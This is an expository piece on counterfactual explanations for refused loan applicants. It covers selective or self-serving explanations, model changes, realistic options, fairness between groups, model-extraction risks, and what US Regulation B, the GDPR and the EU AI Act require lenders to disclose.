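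The lender should still give a specific target. If it wants a rounder number, it should round in the safe direction, since an applicant who needs an income of 41.6 will be refused if she aims for 41. A specific target also helps people who cannot reach it. An applicant who is told she needs "an income of 42" can see that this would take a 31% rise and that she had better look at her debt instead.

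## How can a broad or a narrow explanation harm its recipient?

A lender that tells a refused applicant one way to get approved has chosen it from many. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for a single refusal, and the applicant sees only those the lender shows her. Barocas and colleagues point out that this choice gives the lender a new kind of power over refused applicants, even though explanations are supposed to give them back some control.

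Most research treats a loan decision as a yes or a no, but a lender also sets an interest rate, so each counterfactual leads to a loan at a particular rate. An applicant might be willing to accept only a low-interest loan. If the lender tells her what income would have got her a high-interest one, she doesn't learn how to get the loan she wants, and may assume that no better rate exists. She also can't tell whether the lender picked the rate it thought right for her or the one that earns it the most money.

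### Leaving out the main reason

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. A bank that gives only practical advice will mention the debt and income, but not age. The applicant will then think that their finances were the problem, when they might have had grounds for a complaint.

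Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that such advice shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. They compare the bank to a landlord whose flammable building materials broke safety rules and let a fire spread through an apartment building. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next apartment, but nobody would accept it as an explanation.

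They call the general danger "explanation hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a publishable result. A company can likewise search thousands of counterfactuals for one that suits it, and everything it tells the applicant will be true. They conclude that explanations should aim at understanding before advice.

The two aims conflict mostly when an applicant gets only one counterfactual. A letter that gave both of the bank's counterfactuals would let the applicant complain about the age rule and also start repaying. But even a list of ten options can leave out the age rule, because programs that generate lists usually let the lender mark age as fixed before the search begins. To ensure that the applicant learns about the rule, the lender would have to state its main reasons separately from its advice.

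### Advice that pays the adviser

Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, consider what would happen if advertisers could bid to place advertisements beside explanations and shared the revenue with the company that made the decision. In their example, a company's software rejects a job applicant called Sally. Any of five changes would have got her an interview:

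- an MBA from a top business school
- learning Python, a programming language
- three more years of work experience
- learning German and one more year of experience
- being three years older

Learning Python is probably the easiest for her. But if business schools pay the most for each click, the company earns more by telling her to get an MBA.

Greene and colleagues simulated this with German credit records and DiCE. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for explanations that mentioned any of four features, such as housing or employment. They then scaled up the results from 330 applicants to the roughly 75.5 million credit card applications Americans make each year.

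| What the lender does | Yearly advertising revenue | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gives DiCE's ordinary explanations | $4.5 million | |
| Prefers explanations with the expensive features | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Adds an unnecessary expensive feature | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Refuses more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Refuses more applicants and adds the feature | $45.1 million | 907% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed prices, and the amounts are small. Even the last strategy brings in only about 60 cents per application, and the simulation ignores what a lender loses by turning away good customers. Lenders therefore seem unlikely to turn people down just to earn advertising money. A more realistic risk is that they will choose the explanation that pays them most, since doing so costs them nothing. Even without advertisers, a bank that earns interest on an applicant's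 existing debt has a reason not to recommend repaying it.

The third strategy makes explanations longer but not broader. The extra feature was a telephone, which the applicant usually did not need, so she still got only one route, with an added requirement.

A list of real alternatives reduces the company's power over Sally but doesn't remove it. If she sees all five options, she can choose Python, but the company could show her only three, leaving out Python and the impossible change of age. The MBA, the extra experience and the German lessons would all be valid, and they differ enough to score well on diversity. The company could also put the MBA first and Python last. A lender could offer "an income of 42, or 4.5 years in your job" and never mention the debt. A complete general rule makes such omissions harder, because an applicant who adds up her own score will notice if something is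 missing.

Barocas and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty to give advice that serves the recipient, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Greene and colleagues see a need for independent audits. If a lender gives a list, an auditor would have to check whether each item is valid and what the lender left out.

### When the model changes

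An applicant can follow honest advice and still be refused, because lenders retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that recommendations can stop working over time, even when they account for how one feature affects another.

The advice itself can cause the model to change. Suppose many applicants are advised to clear their debts and do so by borrowing from relatives. Their scores rise, but they are no more able to repay a loan, so a retrained model may give less weight to being free of debt. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice "performatively valid" if it still works under the best model the lender could fit after applicants have acted on it.

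Whether a second option or a range protects the applicant depends on what changes. The lender's applicant has an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 5, and needs 40 points. The table compares three single changes with the middle of the earlier range, which allowed an income of 44 to 48 with a debt of 4 to 6.

| What she achieves | Score now | If the threshold rises to 42 | If each thousand of debt costs 3 points instead of 2 |
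|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 42 | 40 | Refused | Refused with 35 |
| 4.5 years in the job | 40 | Refused | Refused with 35 |
| No debt | 40 | Refused | Approved with 40 |
| Income of 46, debt of 5 | 44 | Approved | Refused with 39 |

If the threshold rises, every item on the list fails, because each one only just reaches 40. Aiming for the middle of the range still works, but only because that income is higher than she needed. If debt starts to count for more, one item on the list still works, but that helps her only if she chose it or can still switch to it.

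*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) gives a different reason for recommending lists. A small change in the applicant's data can produce a very different counterfactual. This argument concerns changes in the input, so it does not show that a list will remain valid under a new model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that address this problem by choosing a set of actions that will probably remain valid across plausible retrained models.

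Such guarantees have limits. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested APΔS, a method that assumes the model will change only slightly. After such changes, 94% to 100% of its counterfactuals still worked. Across all the kinds of change tested, 95% still worked for home-equity credit records, but 59% did for breast cancer records.

A lender could also make its advice more reliable by retraining its model on it. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) proposes adding every counterfactual the lender has given to the new training data, labelled with the promised decision. The new model would then be more likely to approve applicants who followed the advice, though this isn't guaranteed. But each extra option is another promise by the lender, and offering a range commits it to approving every combination inside that range. A lender that has to honour its explanations therefore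 has a reason to keep them narrow.

### Side effects of a change

A range can protect an applicant better than a list can when changing one feature affects another. If the range includes "at least two years in your job", she knows that a new job could lose her the loan. With a list, she learns this only if an item mentions time in the job.

Ranges also help when a higher value is not always better. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant told to aim for three years might wait for five to be safe, and be refused. If she had been given a range of two to four years, she would have known that five was too long.

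Neither the model nor the range covers the rest of the recipient's life. She may need to change jobs for better health insurance, regardless of the effect on her credit score. A second option is then more useful, because she can work on her debt and still change jobs.

### Options that were never realistic

Some counterfactuals fail because nobody in the recipient's position could achieve them. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of an insurer that advises a severely disabled applicant to do more sport and a lender that tells low-skilled applicants to double their salaries.

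Their method links real people who have similar records, and treats links through parts of the data with few people as longer. It then finds the shortest route along these links from the applicant to someone whom the model confidently approves and whom many others resemble. The applicant can rule out steps she is unwilling to take, such as a divorce.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also warn that advice can harm people even when it gets them the result they wanted. If few people in the data resemble a loan applicant after she has followed the advice, the model's approval is less reliable, and she may get a loan that she cannot repay. The researchers tested their method on artificial data and images of handwritten digits, so they did not show that it prevents such defaults.

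In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) compare each recommended change with changes that people have gone through, because a chain of similar people does not show that anybody has moved along it. They used hospital records taken four hours apart and a model that predicted respiratory failure from 1,350 features. DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. Fewer than a third of the patients got any counterfactual that resembled previously observed changes, and about half of all the counterfactuals changed something fixed, such as the patient's religion.

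The researchers had deliberately let DiCE change anything. When they allowed it to change only vital signs, all its counterfactuals were plausible, but it found them for only 120 of the 229 patients. Patients do not choose how their vital signs change over four hours, so this tested whether the counterfactuals were realistic, not whether they were useful as advice.

Their second experiment used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with simulated career changes in place of real histories. Of the counterfactuals from an ordinary search, 93% were valid, but 84% changed a fixed characteristic. A search that favoured realistic changes never changed a fixed characteristic, but only 53% of its counterfactuals were valid, and 22% of people got no valid option. With a threshold of $30,000, which more people reach, 90% were valid. Asemota and Hooker conclude that diversity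 can help but cannot guarantee a plausible option.

### When some groups get fewer options

Two people in the census data show how unequal the options can be. For an unmarried Black woman of 33 with an executive job in the federal government, the ordinary search's best suggestions were to be a white husband or a wife from Scotland, and the realistic search's best suggestions did not work. A married white man of 37 with a high-school education got two realistic options that worked, both involving more education. Asemota and Hooker chose these people as illustrations, so the comparison does not measure the gap between groups. They attribute the woman's lack of options largely to the model's reliance on race and sex differences in earnings.

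*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count the options each group has. An option is one fixed change, such as earning 5,000 more. It is available to a group if it would reverse the decision for at least a set share of the group's refused members (60% in the paper's tests). "Equal choice for recourse" means that two groups have the same number of available options. A separate measure, "equal effectiveness", requires similar shares of each group to succeed.

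They trained a program to produce up to five options and tested it on three datasets. On records used to predict Alzheimer's disease, they compared men and women:

| What the program aimed for | Success rate in each group |
|---|---|
| Similar success rates, with each person using their own best option | 87% and 83% |
| The same number of options for each group | 61.6% and 61.1% |
| Both | 85% and 86% |

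Aiming only for an equal number of options almost closed the gap but left both groups much worse off. Combining the two aims avoided most of this loss and still gave both groups the same number of options. In the other two datasets, which cover income and criminal justice, all three approaches succeeded for more than 90% of people.

The number of options is a crude measure of choice. An option counts only if it works for at least 60% of a group, and one that barely qualifies counts as much as one that works for everybody. "Earn 5 more" and "earn 6 more" can count as two options. Ezzeddine and colleagues checked that the options required changes of similar size in both groups, but the same change can take more effort for some people. For example, working ten more hours a week is harder for someone who looks after a child.

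The count also assumes that people can make the changes. The "actionable" features included a person's age at their latest arrest in the criminal justice data and a cognitive test score in the Alzheimer's data. Nobody can simply decide to change either, so equal numbers of options in these datasets don't show that the two groups had equal opportunities.

### What each extra option gives away

Lenders have their own reasons to keep explanations narrow, including that a competitor could use them to copy the model. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) submitted cases to a model and trained a second model on the decisions and counterfactuals it returned. With 250 cases and one counterfactual for each, the copy matched the original's decisions about 92% of the time on census data and 98% on credit card defaults. Copies trained on decisions alone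 matched only 81% and 89% of the time, even with thousands of cases.

On the census data, the copies became more accurate when the researchers collected three, five or seven counterfactuals per case, and when they gave more weight to diversity. But with 1,000 cases, one counterfactual per case already brought agreement with the original model to about 94%, so more counterfactuals could add little. The experiment is stronger evidence against letting strangers query a model freely than against giving an applicant a second option.

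A lender's scoring rule is easier to uncover if it is a simple formula, since the applicant's short list could be enough to reveal all of it, while "an income of 42" alone could not.

Explanations given to new applicants may also reduce past customers' privacy. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Some of these attacks used the distance to a counterfactual to guess whether a person's record had helped to train the model. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked. A lender could monitor queries for suspicious patterns, but Aïvodji and colleagues expect this to miss copying attacks like theirs, because these need few queries and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

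Lenders also worry about gaming, in which applicants improve their scores without becoming better borrowers. A broader explanation gives applicants more features to manipulate. Honest applicants can also suffer if the lender responds by retraining its model and their own efforts no longer count.

These reasons to limit what a lender reveals don't settle what it owes the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a right to know why a system decided against them, and that they need this knowledge to defend their interests even when they cannot change the result. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar view, that respecting an applicant requires telling her which factors dominated the decision. A lender could meet that obligation by giving its main reasons and a few real alternatives, without offering a tool that answers unlimited "what if" questions.

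## How many reasons, and how specific, does the law require?

American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but not how they could get approved. European law gives applicants a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and a 2025 court judgment accepts a counterfactual as one possible way to explain it.

### The American rule on reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and religion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, maintains Regulation B, the detailed rules under this law. The regulation's section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. A lender that refuses her must either give its reasons or tell her she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be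 "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say her score was too low, so "You are 10 points short" would not be enough.

The CFPB's official commentary on this section, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number or limit, but its guidance is that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary cites no evidence for this. The experiments in which people saw up to 23 counterfactuals don't test it, because it concerns reasons, not options.

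A letter can still contain more than four items. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. These factors are in addition to the lender's own reasons, so the applicant may get two lists in one letter.

Under Regulation B, a lender must name the specific factor that counted against an applicant, but it need not explain how or why the factor did so. It doesn't have to give an amount, or even say whether the factor was too high or too low, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references", according to the CFPB's appendix of sample letters, *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

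The lender must also give a principal reason even if it looks odd or the applicant can do nothing about it. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The hypothetical bank that refused a 65-year-old mainly because of age, but mentioned only debt and income, would break this rule.

### Why a reason is not yet a way to approval

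One of the CFPB's sample forms has 23 reasons for the lender to tick, plus a space for others, but none of them gives a target. Another form lets the lender tick that the applicant's income "is below our minimum requirement" but has no space to state the minimum.

The lender in the loan example could tell its applicant that it refused her because of her income, length of employment and debt. That would be specific enough for Regulation B. But she wouldn't learn how large a change she needed, or that changing one of the three would have been enough.

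The letter might not even mention the change that would be easiest for her. The CFPB accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. With some invented averages, the two comparisons look like this:

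| Points for | Income | Time in job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 32 | 8 | −10 | 30 |
| Average applicant who only just passed | 35 | 14 | −8 | 41 |
| Average of all applicants | 44 | 12 | −12 | 44 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she is 6 points behind on time in her job, 3 on income and 2 on debt, so her time in the job is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points behind on income and 4 on time in her job, but 2 points ahead on debt, so a lender that used this comparison would not give debt as a reason. Yet clearing her debt would have got her the loan, and it may be her easiest option if she has savings.

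This happens because the reasons show where she did worse than other people, while the counterfactuals show what would have changed her result. For example, someone who has less debt than most applicants can still gain enough points to change the result by repaying it.

Regulation B comes closest to showing applicants a way to a better outcome in two cases. First, a lender may make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, for which the CFPB provides a sample letter. The applicant then knows exactly what she can have, but the lender chooses whether to offer anything. Second, if her application is incomplete, the lender may write to her listing what is missing and setting a deadline for sending it. But the CFPB's rules also let the lender refuse her and give the missing information as the reason, if it can't decide without that information.

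### What has changed in the United States

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including two circulars on refusal letters, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. One circular covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other covered the proper use of the sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy organisation, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content. The CFPB's stated reason was a new policy of generally not issuing guidance.

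The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot work out why its model rejected an application must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the NCLC identifies three major changes. The CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't cover neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage. It also weakened the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal, and in August 2026 the commentary still contained the passage about four reasons.

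The first change does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons she is given. If she learns that a neutral-looking factor counted against her and mostly counts against people of her race, the CFPB is now less likely to treat this as discrimination.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than credit decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

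The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

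An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive much more information, including all the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value. For instance, all incomes from 30 to 35 might earn the same number of points. Unlike a region counterfactual, such an interval doesn't show which incomes are high enough for approval.

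The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. But a complicated model does not excuse a company from explaining a decision. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

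The Court of Justice of the European Union also addressed counterfactuals, without using the word. It said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. In a press release, the Court wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Both statements allow a company to explain a decision with counterfactuals, but neither requires it, and the Court did not specify how many variations a company would have to describe.

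The Court also did not require the variations to be ones that CK could bring about. It held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into CK's score. A counterfactual about her sex, like the ones about race in the law school example, could have supported a complaint without giving her useful advice.

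### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human had the final say. The high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, though a simple formula written by hand, like the one in the loan example, may not count as an AI system.

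It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Union postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the amendments don't mention it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates, which would mean that Article 86 already applies.

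However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it legally has no high-risk system, so Article 86 does not apply. It could also cite another amended provision, under which the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. If the decision was fully automated, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

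### The loan letters under both sets of rules

The lender in the loan example could have sent a letter describing the way to approval as one target, a list, a range or a rule. No court has considered these letters, so the table gives only the most likely result of sending each one without further explanation.

| What the lender writes | Enough for Regulation B? | Enough for the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
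| One target: "an income of 42" | Only if income was the sole principal reason | Doubtful |
| A list of four ways to approval | Probably, if it covers every principal reason | Probably |
| A range for income, debt and time in the job | Uncertain | Probably |
| The rule: "10 points short", with the points for each change | Uncertain | Probably, because the formula is simple |
| "Improve your finances" | No | No |

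The single target is the weakest of the four because it includes only income. The applicant would not learn that the lender also used her debt and her time in the job, whereas the list includes all three factors.

The range does too, but it could mislead her about the reasons. It requires at least two years in the job, which she already has, so she might conclude that this didn't count against her. But if the lender compared her with people who only just passed, her time in the job was the main reason. The rule has a different weakness under Regulation B, because it gives every applicant the same rates and doesn't single out what mattered most in her case.

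Under the GDPR, the rule is acceptable only because it fits into a sentence or two. For a model that uses hundreds of features, a complete rule would be the kind of complex formula that the Court rejected, and a few well-chosen counterfactuals would probably be more useful.

The lender could remove most of these doubts by giving its reasons before the options: "We refused you mainly because of your time in your job, your income and your debt. Any one of the following changes would have been enough." To satisfy Article 86, the lender would also have to say that a computer scored her application and explain how the lender used the score.

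### No duty to give advice

None of these provisions requires a lender to tell an applicant how to get approved next time. Regulation B requires reasons, the GDPR requires an explanation that the applicant can use to contest the decision, and Article 86 requires an account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Lenders in the EU must also follow consumer credit laws, which may add other duties.

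The provisions don't forbid such advice either. American lenders can design their own letters, and the CFPB's remark about four reasons doesn't stop them from adding a list of options. But a lender that gives an applicant a target has no duty under these provisions to honour it later. Even when an American lender makes a counteroffer, Regulation B doesn't require the lender to keep it open for any set time.
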